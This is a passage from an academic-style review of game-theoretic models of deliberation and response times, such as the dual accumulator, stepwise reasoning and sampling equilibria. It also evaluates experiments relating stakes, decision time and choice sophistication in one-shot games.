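and adds the opponent's payoffs against that action to his totals:

Bⱼ(t) = Bⱼ(t−1) + w(j, i).

An action's salience, s, is how much it stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs. It is zero unless stated otherwise. The parameter λ determines how strongly the leading actions attract her attention. At λ = 0 she samples all actions equally often, and at very high values she thinks almost only about the leading action. After T steps she chooses whichever of her own actions has the highest total.

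In the original game, meeting Ben is worth 4 to Ann at the café and 1 at the park. Let λ be 0.5, equivalent to 0.02 on the 0-to-100 payoff scale that Golman and colleagues use. At first, Ann is equally likely to imagine Ben in either place. Suppose she imagines him at the café. Her total for the café rises to 4, so she next imagines herself there with probability 88%. If she does, Ben would earn 1 at the park and nothing at the café, so she adds 1 to his total for the park and, at the second step, imagines him there with probability 62%. The table shows what happens if she samples the more likely action every time from then on.

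| Step | Imagines Ben at | Ann's totals (café, park) | Imagines herself at | Ben's totals (café, park) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | café | 4, 0 | café | 0, 1 |
| 2 | park | 4, 1 | café | 0, 2 |
| 3 | park | 4, 2 | café | 0, 3 |
| 4 | park | 4, 3 | café | 0, 4 |

By step 4, Ann clearly expects Ben to go to the park, so her best response would be to go there too. But because of her first sample, the café still leads by 4 to 3. If she has to stop now, she goes to the café, but two more steps like the last three would change her mind. So a player in this model may not best-respond to her final beliefs. Ann responds to everything she has imagined so far, and with these payoffs she chooses the café if she has imagined Ben there more than one time in five.

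The players don't have to be in equilibrium either. If both stop after four steps, with λ = 0.5, Ann goes to the café 98% of the time and Ben 34% of the time. Ben would earn more by always going to the park, but his deliberation doesn't depend on what Ann actually does. Each player in effect runs fictitious play mentally, with random sampling and a limited number of rounds.

### Longer deliberation and higher payoffs

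In the altered game, where Ann loses 1 by going to the park wherever Ben is, Ben should go to the park. With λ = 0.5, he does so 50% of the time after one step, 37% after two, 60% after three and 87% after four. After two steps, the café looks better to him if he has imagined Ann at the park even once, because having the café to himself is worth 2. With more steps, he imagines her at the park less often. Golman and colleagues therefore predict that people under time pressure will make noisier and less sophisticated choices.

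Ann never goes to the park in this game, however short her deliberation, because she earns more at the café against every action she could imagine. In quantal response equilibrium she would sometimes go there, just as she would sometimes make any other mistake that lowered her payoff by the same amount. Golman and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose such dominated actions less than 10% of the time. A prediction of exactly zero is too strong, but adding a little noise would fix that.

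The traveller's dilemma shows that changing payoffs can change behaviour without changing best responses. Two players each claim a multiple of 10 between 20 and 90. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size, between 10 and 20. A player's best response is always to claim 10 less than the other, if possible, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 20. In experiments, people claim much more than 20, and claim more when the bonus is small.

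In the dual accumulator model, a player who imagines an opponent claiming 90 favours a claim of 80 over a claim of 20 by 60 points. When she imagines an opponent claiming 20, she favours the low claim by only the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 11, it takes six thoughts of an opponent claiming 20 to outweigh one thought of an opponent claiming 90. With a bonus of 19 it takes four, so high claims lose some of their advantage. The model can't explain why some people claim the maximum, because a claim of 80 never does worse than 90 and sometimes does better.

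Since each round of undercutting takes time, slower players should also make lower claims. The direction is less clear in a game devised by David Kreps, in which one player chooses between top and bottom. Golman and colleagues find in their simulations that this player chooses top more often when T is small, but when they list predictions across games, they expect people with a high T to choose top more often.

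Raising the stakes causes a different difficulty. In the model, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten and leaving T unchanged. In an earlier version, *A Cognitive Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (2017), Golman and Bhatia simulate a game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose Hi, a smaller amount if they both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. At moderate values of λ, the players usually choose Hi. But when λ is extremely large, a player keeps imagining whatever she imagined first, so she chooses Lo half the time. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that people would coordinate worse if the prizes were enormous. Golman and colleagues avoid this by rescaling payoffs to a common range, but rescaling each game separately implies that stakes have no effect. Golman and colleagues leave the right way of rescaling to future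 work.

Salience lets the model address behaviour that most rival models don't cover. Suppose one player hides behind one of four doors labelled A, B, A and A, and another tries to find him. Both tend to choose the third door, which is neither at an end nor oddly labelled. In the simulations, the seeker first imagines the hider behind the more conspicuous doors, then realises that the hider would avoid them. However, Golman and colleagues chose the four salience values by hand and admit that the predicted choices are somewhat too sensitive to them.

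### How well it predicts choices

Golman and colleagues compared the model with its rivals using data published by Stahl and Wilson in 1995. Forty-eight people each played twelve symmetric games with three actions, once each and without feedback. The rivals included level-k reasoning (with and without random errors), quantal response equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model and noisy introspection. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below her own. In noisy introspection, players reason about each other's reasoning but make errors at every stage.

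The researchers fitted each model to a person's choices in eleven of the games, used it to predict the choice in the twelfth, and repeated this for every game. The score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what the person did, counting the chosen action as 1 and the others as 0. Giving each action a probability of one third would score 0.222.

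| Model | Parameters per person | Error when fitted to all twelve games | Error on the held-out game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual accumulator | 2 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| Level-k with errors | 2 | 0.165 | 0.200 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (observed mixture) | 1 | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (Poisson mixture) | 1 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Quantal response | 1 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Level-k | 1 | 0.187 | 0.221 |
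| Noisy introspection | 2 | 0.110 | 0.230 |

The dual accumulator's error is 11% below that of the next best model, and its improvement on pure guessing is twice as large. Plain level-k and quantal response hardly beat guessing. Noisy introspection fits the full data best but predicts worse than guessing, a clear case of overfitting. Golman and colleagues report that every difference from the dual accumulator is significant at the 0.001 level. But their test treats the 576 predictions as independent, although each person contributed twelve, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

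Level-k does badly here partly because people don't keep to one level. Random choice described 35 of the 48 people better than any fixed level of reasoning did, so the fits put them at level 0. In a single game, a group can look like a mixture of level-1 and level-2 players even if hardly anyone reasons at the same level from one game to the next.

The estimates for individuals give less support to the link between the two accumulators, which is the feature that makes the model strategic. The link has no effect for 15 of the 48 people. For 12 of them the best-fitting λ is zero, so they sample the opponent's actions equally often whatever his payoffs are. For the other three the best-fitting T is one, so they stop before thinking about the opponent's payoffs can affect their choice.

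For many of the others, λ is implausibly high. Its median is 1.8, whereas Golman and colleagues used 0.01 to reproduce behaviour across a range of games. At 1.8, an action that leads by two points out of a possible hundred is 37 times as likely to come to mind, so almost all the randomness comes from the first sample. The suspected cause is overfitting, since there were only twelve choices per person.

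The data also contained no response times, so although T helps to fit the choices, the test can't show whether people with a high T thought for longer.

### Reasoning one step further

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta start from level-k reasoning and ask why a player stops at a particular level. In their model, a player acts as if she compares the cost of one more step of reasoning with its value. The cost depends on her ability and the difficulty of the game, and the value depends on the payoffs.

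In an earlier version with the same title, Alaoui and Penta (2014) use a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and players who name the same number each get 10 extra. An unreflective player says 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the process stops.

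If c(k) is the cost of step k and v(k) is its value, the player stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

Suppose the first four steps cost her 2, 5, 12 and 3, and every later step costs 1. If each step is worth 10 to her, she stops after two, because the third costs more than it is worth. If a larger bonus raises the value to 13, she takes the third step and, because all the later steps cost less, goes on to 11. A small increase in stakes can therefore change her behaviour a lot or not at all. This cost pattern could describe someone who struggles at first and then sees how the whole chain works.

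The number she names also depends on her beliefs about her opponent. If she has taken four steps but believes he stopped after one and said 19, she says 18. If she thinks he is more sophisticated than she is, she acts on all four steps and says 16, because she can't follow his reasoning beyond her own limit. If she thinks he underestimates her, she may expect less sophisticated play from him and name a higher number. So her number doesn't reveal how far she reasoned, since someone who says 18 may have taken two steps or nine.

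Alaoui and Penta put almost no restrictions on the shape of the costs, so some set of costs will fit any result in a single game. They therefore derive predictions only for changes between games with the same chain of best responses, where the costs should be the same. The theory predicts that raising the payoff differences in such games never makes a player reason less. Their experiments with this number game support the prediction.

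*Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Penta and Alaoui, 2022) identifies the conditions under which we can describe someone's decision to stop thinking as weighing the cost of further thought against its value. The paper claims only that people behave *as if* they weighed the two, so it doesn't need to explain how they decide how much effort to spend on the weighing.

### Stopping without new evidence

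If each step takes some time, the theory also predicts response times, but they vary for different reasons than in a sampling model. Ann's reasoning involves no random draws, so if she faced the same game again with the same ability and stakes, and no memory of the first time, she would stop at the same step. A sampler in her position would sometimes stop early, after a run of clear evidence, and sometimes late. In Alaoui and Penta's model, response times vary only when the people, games or stakes differ.

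The models also make different predictions about close decisions. Alaoui and Penta assume that the value of reasoning rises with the payoff differences between actions. If the café and the park are worth nearly the same to Ann whatever Ben does, she has little reason to think and should decide quickly. If their expected values are nearly equal only because she expects Ben at the café one time in five, the payoff differences are unchanged and she should take her usual time, so neither case produces time-revealed indifference.

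Alaoui and Penta also assume that a player's understanding of a game doesn't depend on whom she is playing. So if we replace a clever opponent with one she considers naive, her action may change, but the number of steps of reasoning she takes should not. They mention an alternative in which she stops as soon as she thinks she has reasoned one step further than her opponent. Response times could help distinguish the two.

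Their player looks only one step ahead. This was a weakness in the myopic Matcher, who refused an almost free draw because no single draw could change her mind. In a companion note to *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2021) analyze a player with two possible steps who, like the optimal Matcher, takes into account that the first step may make the second worthwhile.

To plan like this, she must know in advance what each step could reveal. The Matcher knows this because a draw can only show an a or a b. But someone working through a new game can't list the insights she hasn't had yet, and Alaoui and Penta think this is what it means for reasoning to be limited. That seems right for a new argument, but less so for a familiar type of puzzle, where people often have a fair idea of what another minute of thinking would reveal.

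More reasoning isn't always better, either. In the original game between Ann and Ben, the best responses form a cycle. If Ann starts by imagining both of them at the café, she plans to go there after one step of reasoning, to the park after two or three, and back to the café after four or five. Higher stakes might move her further along the cycle, but neither action is more sophisticated than the other.

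### Samples of a fixed size

The oldest models of sampling in games have no stopping decision. Osborne and Rubinstein proposed one in 1998, which Noti (2021) calls payoff-sampling equilibrium in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*. Each player tries each of her actions against a separate sample of opponents and picks the one that earned the most. She doesn't need to know the payoff table. If Ann and Ben each try both places once and break ties with a coin toss, Ann goes to the café 62% of the time and Ben 50%.

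In Osborne and Rubinstein's 2003 version, a player observes k of her opponents' actions, treats the proportions in her sample as the true ones, and best-responds. Suppose Ann and Ben each observe two past choices. Ann prefers the café if Ben goes there more than one time in five, so seeing him there once is enough. Ben prefers the park only if Ann goes to the café more than two times in three, so he has to see her there both times. If p and q are the frequencies with which Ann and Ben go to the café,

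p = 1 − (1 − q)² and q = 1 − p².

The solution is p = 72% and q = 48%, compared with 67% and 20% in the Nash equilibrium and 76% and 43% in quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1. The model also produces the own-payoff effect. If meeting at the café is worth only 1 to Ann, she is indifferent after seeing Ben once in each place, and her frequency p falls from 72% to 62%.

In the altered game, Ann always goes to the café. Every sample shows her there, so Ben always goes to the park, even if k is one. Golman and colleagues therefore consider such equilibria unsuitable for games that people play only once, because many people fail to take this second step of reasoning in them. They note, though, that the models were meant for behaviour that has settled after long experience.

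Salant and Cherry (2020) generalised the idea by letting players draw other inferences from their samples. For example, Ben might update a uniform prior, as he does in sequential sampling equilibrium, instead of using the sample proportion as his estimate.

Noti uses experiments by Selten and Chmura (2008), in which people played games with two actions each for 200 rounds. A sample size of 12 fitted these data best. Both kinds of sampling equilibrium, as well as quantal response equilibrium, described behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did. Noti notes that some of Selten and Chmura's original fits contained mistakes, so their ranking of these models deserves less trust than the finding that all of them outperformed Nash equilibrium.

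*Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* combines a fixed sample with the logit errors of quantal response. A player observes k actions, works out the payoffs as if the sample were representative, and chooses by the logit formula. Suppose everyone in a large population chooses A or B. Two people who meet earn 2 each if both chose A, 1 each if both chose B, and nothing otherwise. Each person observes one other person's action. Without logit errors, everyone copies the action they observed, and any share of A is an equilibrium.

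Now add logit errors with λ = 4. Someone who saw an A chooses A 99.97% of the time. Someone who saw a B expects to lose only half as much from a mistake, and so chooses A by mistake 1.8% of the time. If x is the share choosing A,

x = 0.9997x + 0.018(1 − x),

and x is 98%. If people knew the true share instead, there would also be an equilibrium with only 2% choosing A. People with less information are thus certain to end up at the better outcome, because a few mistaken A's can spread by imitation. The paper proves that the equilibrium is unique in every game if people observe one action, and in every two-action game if they observe two.

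Sampling also systematically favours some actions. In the earlier example, Ben goes to the café one time in ten and Ann recalls three occasions. With λ = 4, she goes to the café 12% of the time if she knows the true frequency and 27% of the time if she relies on the three occasions. She rarely goes there anyway, so a sample that makes the café look worse than it is hardly changes her behaviour, but she often goes when the sample makes it look better. The paper shows that in large samples this works like a bonus added to actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of their competitors. With λ = 1 the effect nearly vanishes in this example, because she already goes to the café 38% of the time through logit errors.

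### Why a fixed sample can't explain response times

Suppose each observation takes Ann two seconds. With k = 2, she takes four seconds to decide, whether Ben was at the café both times or only once. We therefore can't infer from her time what she saw or how close the decision was. If we add random variation for reading and pressing a key, her times will differ, but they will still be unrelated to her choices. For the Clasher who stops after two matching draws and otherwise takes a third, decision time does depend on what he sees.

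We could let k vary between people. People with larger samples would then be slower and, on average, better informed, so slower answers would tend to be better. But a single person's slow and fast answers would still be equally good. We could also let k grow with the stakes. People would then take longer over important decisions, but they still wouldn't slow down when the options were close.

The dual accumulator has the same limitation, because T is fixed before Ann starts. Golman and colleagues suggest that a threshold might account better for response times. If Ann stopped as soon as one of her totals led by 3, she would choose the café after imagining Ben there once. She would choose the park only after imagining him there three times in a row, so that choice would take longer. With the same threshold, tripling the payoffs would make her decide after a single thought every time, whereas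 people in dominance-solvable games tend to take longer when stakes are higher. The threshold would have to rise with the payoffs, and the model does not explain why it should.

In the table below, "higher stakes" means that we multiply all payoffs by the same number, and "nearly equal options" have similar expected payoffs given the player's beliefs. Some entries need an extra assumption about time, which we state in the table.

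| Model | Higher stakes | Nearly equal options | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | No change | Still takes the better option every time; no prediction about time | Lower levels, if each step takes time |
| Quantal response | Fewer mistakes; no prediction about time | Choices close to even; no prediction about time | No prediction, unless λ falls |
| Alaoui and Penta's stepwise reasoning | As many steps or more, so never faster | No slowing; possibly faster if payoffs are close whatever the opponent does | Fewer steps for anyone who would have gone further |
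| Dual accumulator | More attention to leading actions, same time; no change if payoffs are rescaled | Choices vary with the samples; same time | Noisier and less sophisticated choices |
| Fixed-sample equilibrium | No change | Choices depend on a few draws; same time | More sampling error, if k falls |
| Sampling logit equilibrium | Fewer logit errors, but the same sample and the same time | Choices vary with the sample and logit noise; same time | More sampling error, if k falls |
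| Sequential sampling equilibrium | Same as cheaper draws, so often more sampling | Slow players are closer to indifferent when they stop | Less sampling and more reliance on the prior, if a deadline limits the draws |

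## Experiments that time choices in one-shot games

To test these predictions, an experimenter has to time people in games they haven't been able to learn from experience. Friedman and Ward (2019) came close in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* by having people play six versions of matching pennies several times each without ever telling them what their opponents had done. Gonçalves later used their data to check the predictions of sequential sampling equilibrium.

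### Matching pennies without feedback

The 164 participants played in a laboratory at Columbia University, and each kept the role of Matcher or Clasher throughout. They earned points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $10. A Clasher earned 20 points whenever the actions differed, and a Matcher earned 20 for matching on b. For matching on a, the Matcher earned 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 points, depending on the version of the game.

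In Nash equilibrium, the Matcher chooses a half the time in every version. Gonçalves finds an own-payoff effect instead. In a logit regression, the fitted frequency of a among Matchers rises from 33% when it pays 1 point to 51% when it pays 80. Among Clashers it falls from 82% to 23%, compared with 95% and 20% in Nash equilibrium. (These figures assume that the regression measures the payoff as a probability of winning. If it used units of 20 points, the linear version would give frequencies above 100%.)

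The Clashers had never seen a Matcher's choice in these games, and their own payoffs were the same in every version, so they must have been responding to the Matchers' payoffs. This is hard to explain if players learn about each other only from a record of past play. If the Clashers sampled anything, they probably sampled Matchers they imagined looking at the payoff table.

Sequential sampling equilibrium also predicts that Clashers choose b more often and faster when the Matcher's payoff to a rises. Consistent with this, Gonçalves finds that by any given time, more Clashers had chosen b and fewer had chosen a in the versions where that payoff was higher.

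But this is a weak test of speed. Suppose a Clasher's response time is unrelated to his choice, and half of all Clashers answer within 15 seconds. If 18% choose b in one version and 77% in another, then about 9% and 38% will have chosen b within 15 seconds. The data would show the predicted pattern even though nobody had become faster. A better test would compare response times across versions only among Clashers who chose b. In the earlier example with c = 0.021, the share of b choices that come within two draws rises from 50% to 64%, so sampling can produce a real increase in speed.

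Gonçalves tests time-revealed indifference more directly, using the beliefs that some participants reported. If a Matcher earns 80 points for matching on a and 20 for matching on b, she is indifferent when she thinks the Clasher will choose a 20% of the time. A reported belief of 50% is then 30 percentage points from indifference. Gonçalves regresses this distance on the logarithm of response time, allowing for a different average in each role and version. The coefficient is −2.96, with a standard error of 0.79, from 3,300 observations.

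This means that when the response time doubles, the reported belief is about two percentage points closer to indifference. Someone who takes a minute is about four points closer than someone who takes 15 seconds. The difference is small, given that beliefs can be up to 80 points from indifference in the version with the highest payoff. Its precision is also doubtful, because the 3,300 observations appear to come from 110 people who reported 30 beliefs each, and the standard error does not account for the similarity between one person's answers.

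Gonçalves calls the evidence suggestive and points out several problems with the data. Before choosing an action, participants reported their beliefs about what their opponents had done in an earlier stage of the experiment. They had to wait at least ten seconds before reporting, which hides any differences among people who would have answered sooner. They also showed signs of learning from playing the same game repeatedly, even without feedback.

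Another problem is that the regression compares different people. Cautious people may take longer over everything and also avoid stating extreme probabilities. This would produce the same negative coefficient even if no individual were slower when closer to indifference. Gonçalves could check this by comparing each person's slow answers with their own fast ones.

### Slow choices in coordination games

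In a coordination game, players do better if they choose the same action. Schotter and Trevino (2020), in *Is response time predictive of choice?*, used a global game, a coordination game in which each player has slightly different information about the payoffs.

Two players each decided whether to pay 18 to invest in a project. The project's value varied from round to round, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. If the value was between 0 and 100, an investor received it only if the other player also invested. Above 100, one investor was enough, and below 0 nobody should have invested. Each player saw an estimate of the value whose error had a standard deviation of 1. The best strategy is to invest whenever the estimate is above a threshold, at which the player is indifferent between investing and not investing.

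Eighty-four students played 50 rounds in this form. In the last 25 rounds, about 90% of them behaved as if they had a threshold. The median threshold was 21, well below the equilibrium threshold of 35. Schotter and Trevino then asked whether the estimate each person had spent longest considering in rounds 2 to 25 would have predicted that person's threshold.

The median difference between that estimate and the eventual threshold was only 3.5, which is not significantly different from zero. The same was true of the second-slowest round, but in the third-slowest the difference was 11.1. An estimate from a randomly chosen round would typically be nearly 30 above the threshold. Slow choices therefore tended to occur near indifference.

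The method is much less useful for predicting what one person will do. The difference between a person's predicted and eventual thresholds had a standard deviation of 47, compared with about 54 when the prediction came from a randomly chosen round. A few very large misses may account for much of this. Thresholds calculated from people's early choices differed from their later ones with a standard deviation of only 20. Schotter and Trevino report that times predict about as well as choices, but their comparison uses whichever of the two slowest rounds was closer to the person's eventual threshold, a selection that requires already knowing that threshold.

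Across all participants, choices took longer when the estimate was closer to the person's threshold, as the DDM predicts. The fitted time is about 4.6 seconds at the threshold and falls by 0.13 seconds for every ten points of distance. (The text describes the dependent variable as the logarithm of time, but that would make the fitted time at the threshold over 100 seconds.) Schotter and Trevino report that the prediction fails at the individual level.

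Schotter and Trevino explain this by dividing people into two types, intuitionists and learners. Intuitionists seem to have a threshold in mind from the start, and they slow down the first time they see an estimate close to it. Learners pass quickly over estimates close to their eventual threshold because they haven't settled on it yet. The distinction makes sense, since a slow choice can only show what the person was indifferent about at the time. However, Schotter and Trevino classify someone as a learner if an earlier estimate was closer to the threshold than the one in the chosen slow round. A person whose slow round comes early has seen few earlier estimates and will usually count as an intuitionist. This makes it unsurprising that the median slow round was the 4th for intuitionists and the 14th for learners.

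The students also kept the same partner throughout and saw the result of every round, so their slow choices may reflect learning about that partner as well as reasoning about the game.

In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) removed this possibility by giving no feedback and pairing people with a new partner every round. Their 300 online participants each played 300 rounds. Investing paid 63 if the partner also invested and 47 if not, while not investing paid a known amount, θ, that changed from round to round. If both players have a threshold of 55, they are indifferent when θ is 55.

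Half the participants saw values of θ that varied around 55 with a standard deviation of 20, while the other half saw values with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Frydman and Nunnari expected people to perceive each value less precisely when the range was wider. They then compared choices in rounds where θ was between 47 and 63, so that both groups faced the same payoffs.

The probability of investing fell by 4.0 percentage points for each extra point of θ in the wide-range group and by 6.2 in the narrow-range group. People in the wide-range group also took significantly longer at the same θ. A lower drift would explain both results, because it makes choices slower and less sensitive to payoffs. Frydman and Nunnari suggest that the game may be more complex to play when θ varies widely. Since they assigned the ranges at random, the difference in times can't be due to one group having slower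 people.

Gonçalves cites both coordination experiments as evidence that slow choices go with indifference. But people may be slow near the threshold for a reason that has little to do with the other player. As Frydman and Nunnari note, psychologists have known since the 1960s that people make more mistakes when they quickly compare two numbers that are close together. Someone who wants to invest whenever θ is below 55 may find 54 harder than 20 just because 54 is closer to 55.

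In a second experiment, Frydman and Nunnari had people play against a computer and told them what strategy it would follow. This removed any uncertainty about what the other player would do, but people still made errors. The researchers estimate that about half of the noise in the original choices came from imprecise perception of the payoffs. If response times have a similar origin, people who choose slowly in this game may be spending much of that time on arithmetic.

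### Guessing games: slow people and hard problems

In a typical guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player assumes the others guess at random and average about 50, so they pick 33. A level-2 player assumes the others are level-1 players and picks 22, and higher levels pick numbers closer to zero. A low number is therefore a rough sign of more reasoning, so we can test whether people who pick low numbers take longer to choose.

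Gonçalves cites work by Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), Rubinstein (2016), and Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2021), in which faster decisions went with less sophisticated actions in dominance-solvable games. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also used versions of the game in which players request between 11 and 20 tokens. In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2026) reanalysed the data from those games and found that slower players made more sophisticated requests.

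Ariel Rubinstein has collected choices and response times from very large numbers of people through a website. According to Schotter and Trevino, Rubinstein (2007) distinguished intuitive choices from those that need serious thought and those that seem to have no reason behind them, and found that the choices needing thought took longer. Rubinstein (2016) then classified people by how often they choose the more contemplative actions. However, if we call an action contemplative because the people who chose it were slow, we can't use their slowness as evidence that it required more thought. This circularity is easier to avoid in dominance-solvable games, because the rounds of elimination rank the actions without reference to time.

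Even with a good ranking, a correlation between time and sophistication can have several causes. Suppose half the players are careful, take 90 seconds, and choose the sophisticated action 60% of the time. The other half are in a hurry, take 30 seconds, and choose it 30% of the time. Slow choices are then twice as likely to be sophisticated. But the careful players may be both more patient and better at mathematics, in which case making a hurried player wait another minute would not improve the choice.

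Comparing slow and fast choices by the same person can give the opposite result. Gill and Prowse (2023) studied people who played a guessing game repeatedly and saw the results, and compared each decision time with the person's usual time in the same kind of situation. When people thought for longer than usual, they won less often and their choices moved away from Nash equilibrium, probably because something about the round confused them. This pattern resembles decreasing accuracy in individual choices, where slower decisions are less often correct.

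Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman tracked each person's guess while the person was still thinking. People could change their answer at any time and were paid according to their answer at a randomly chosen moment, so they had a reason to enter their best guess straight away and update it when they thought of a better one. The procedure records how each person's answer changes, so differences between people can't explain those changes. But it may also affect how people think, because they have to commit to an answer before they have finished.

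### Changing the stakes at random

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves controlled for differences between people by assigning stakes at random. Each of their 1,714 participants made one paid choice in one of two dominance-solvable games. This table shows the points a player earned in the easier game.

| Player's action | Opponent: 1 | Opponent: 2 | Opponent: 3 | Opponent: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
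| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Action 2 always earns more than action 3, which always earns more than action 4. The first round of elimination removes actions 3 and 4, and action 1 is then better than action 2. In the harder game, both payoffs of 80 become 10. Each round then removes only one action, so it takes three rounds to reach action 1. A level-1 player picks action 2 in the easier game and action 3 in the harder one.

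Each point added one percentage point to a player's chance of receiving a larger payment instead of $2. The larger payment was $22 for players with high stakes and $2.50 for players with low stakes. An advantage of ten points was therefore worth $2 on average at high stakes and 5 cents at low stakes. The payoff table was the same for both groups.

The researchers also varied the opponent's stakes separately. This matters because a player with high stakes may behave differently if she expects her opponent to react to them. To give a high-stakes player a low-stakes opponent, they matched her with someone from a group whose members all had low stakes and played against each other. Her action did not affect that person's payoff, and she knew how the matching worked. Comparing her with a low-stakes player who faced the same group therefore isolates the effect of her own stakes.

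| Game | Own stakes | Opponent's stakes | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | High | High | 57% | 28% | 9% | 6% | 97 |
| Easier | High | Low | 50% | 35% | 9% | 6% | 82 |
| Easier | Low | High | 37% | 36% | 15% | 12% | 62 |
| Easier | Low | Low | 32% | 40% | 17% | 11% | 66 |
| Harder | High | High | 15% | 48% | 30% | 6% | 114 |
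| Harder | High | Low | 14% | 43% | 37% | 6% | 94 |
| Harder | Low | High | 16% | 34% | 38% | 12% | 70 |
| Harder | Low | Low | 14% | 32% | 43% | 11% | 55 |

People took about 45% longer to respond in both games when their own stakes were higher. In the easier game, higher stakes raised the frequency of action 1 by 20 percentage points and lowered the combined frequency of actions 3 and 4 by 13 points. In the harder game, they lowered the frequency of action 4 by 5 points and had no detectable effect on the frequency of action 1, but people moved from action 3 to action 2.

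In the harder game, action 1 was not the best choice against the opponents people actually faced. By my calculation from the frequencies in the table, it would have earned an average of 34 points against low-stakes opponents, compared with 48 for action 2, and 44 against high-stakes opponents, compared with 46. Someone who understood the game perfectly and predicted their opponents correctly would have chosen action 2, so the result need not reflect a limit on how far people can reason.

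The two games also show why pooling times from different problems is risky. When both players had high stakes, people took longer in the harder game and chose action 1 much less often. Within each game, though, slower people were more likely to choose the best action against their actual opponents. A researcher who measured sophistication by whether people chose action 1 and pooled the two games could find almost any relationship between sophistication and time, depending on how many people had played each game.

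The main results replicated in a second sample. The researchers recruited 834 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk in January 2020 and another 880 on Prolific in January 2026. For the second sample they simplified the instructions and drew less attention to the stakes, in case people had been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The Prolific participants chose dominated actions less often, but they responded to stakes in much the same way.

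Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier had also varied the size of the bonus in their number games. In the reanalysis by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, a higher bonus increased response times on average. It increased them in five of the eight versions, decreased them in two and had no effect in one. So higher stakes usually make people think for longer, but this can depend on the game.

### What the change in stakes rules out

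Nash equilibrium, level-k reasoning and the fixed-sample models predict that higher stakes have no effect, so each needs an addition to explain these results. The dual accumulator model allows higher stakes to change choices but not response times.

If more people with low stakes didn't bother and answered at random, that would explain their short times and dominated choices, but not why people chose action 3 less often in the harder game when stakes were high. Random players would choose that action 25% of the time, and people chose it more often than that. If high stakes had only reduced the number of random players, action 3 should have become more common. Its average frequency instead fell from 40% to 34%, so at least some people must have changed how they reasoned.

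Quantal response equilibrium can explain this fall, because action 3 earned less than action 2 and people make fewer costly mistakes when stakes are high. It explains participants' beliefs about their opponents less easily. Each participant also reported how likely the opponent was to choose each action, and could earn money for accuracy. When participants' own stakes were higher, the probability they assigned to dominated actions fell by 8 percentage points in the easier game and 2 in the harder one. The opponents' behaviour was the same at both stake levels, so a participant who only made fewer mistakes when choosing would have had no reason to report different beliefs.

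The beliefs also became more accurate in most respects, as we would expect if people had thought harder about their opponents. Both sequential sampling equilibrium and Alaoui and Penta's stepwise model allow for this, but neither explains all the results. In sequential sampling equilibrium, players always choose the best action given their beliefs, whereas people in the experiment did so about 40% to 50% of the time at low stakes and 60% to 70% at high stakes. Some of the gap may come from people reporting their beliefs inaccurately, but Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that higher stakes both reduce mistakes and increase reasoning. I think this is the most plausible reading.

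The beliefs about high-stakes opponents are a more serious problem for the idea that people sample real behaviour. In the easier game, action 1 was 25 percentage points more common when both players had high stakes than when both had low stakes. Yet high-stakes players expected it to be only 4 points more common among high-stakes opponents than among low-stakes ones. If each player had started with a uniform prior over the opponent's four frequencies and then taken a fixed number of accurate draws, a 4-point shift would correspond to less than one draw. These players spent about a minute and a half on the decision, so it is hard to believe they sampled so little. More likely, they imagined their opponents' behaviour and underestimated how much the stakes would change it.

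Varying opponents' stakes also tests an assumption in Alaoui and Penta's model, that a player's understanding of a game doesn't depend on whom she is playing. If that assumption holds, she should think for equally long whatever her opponent's stakes. People did so in the easier game, but in the harder game they took almost 20% longer when their opponents had high stakes. They may have kept reasoning until they thought they were ahead of an opponent they expected to think harder. It is unclear why they would do this only in the harder game.

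Because stakes were randomly assigned, we can conclude that higher stakes caused both longer times and better choices, but not that the extra time caused the better choices. People with high stakes may also have concentrated harder during each second. When Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves include response time in their regression, the effect of a player's own stakes on choosing the best action falls from 20 to 14 percentage points in the easier game and from 13 to 9 in the harder one. So at most about a third of the improvement seems to be associated with longer deliberation, and even that figure assumes that time has the same effect on everyone and that differences in response time don't reflect differences in ability. An experimenter could test this more directly by keeping stakes constant and randomly requiring some people to wait another minute before they answer.

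## Diffusion models fitted to cooperation and sharing

Some researchers have fitted the ordinary DDM to games in the same way as to choices between two snacks, without modelling how players form expectations. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, analysed a version in which two cooperators earn 7 cents each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 10 cents and the cooperator earns nothing. Within a single round, defecting never earns a player less than cooperating would, yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

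### Telling a leaning from a preference

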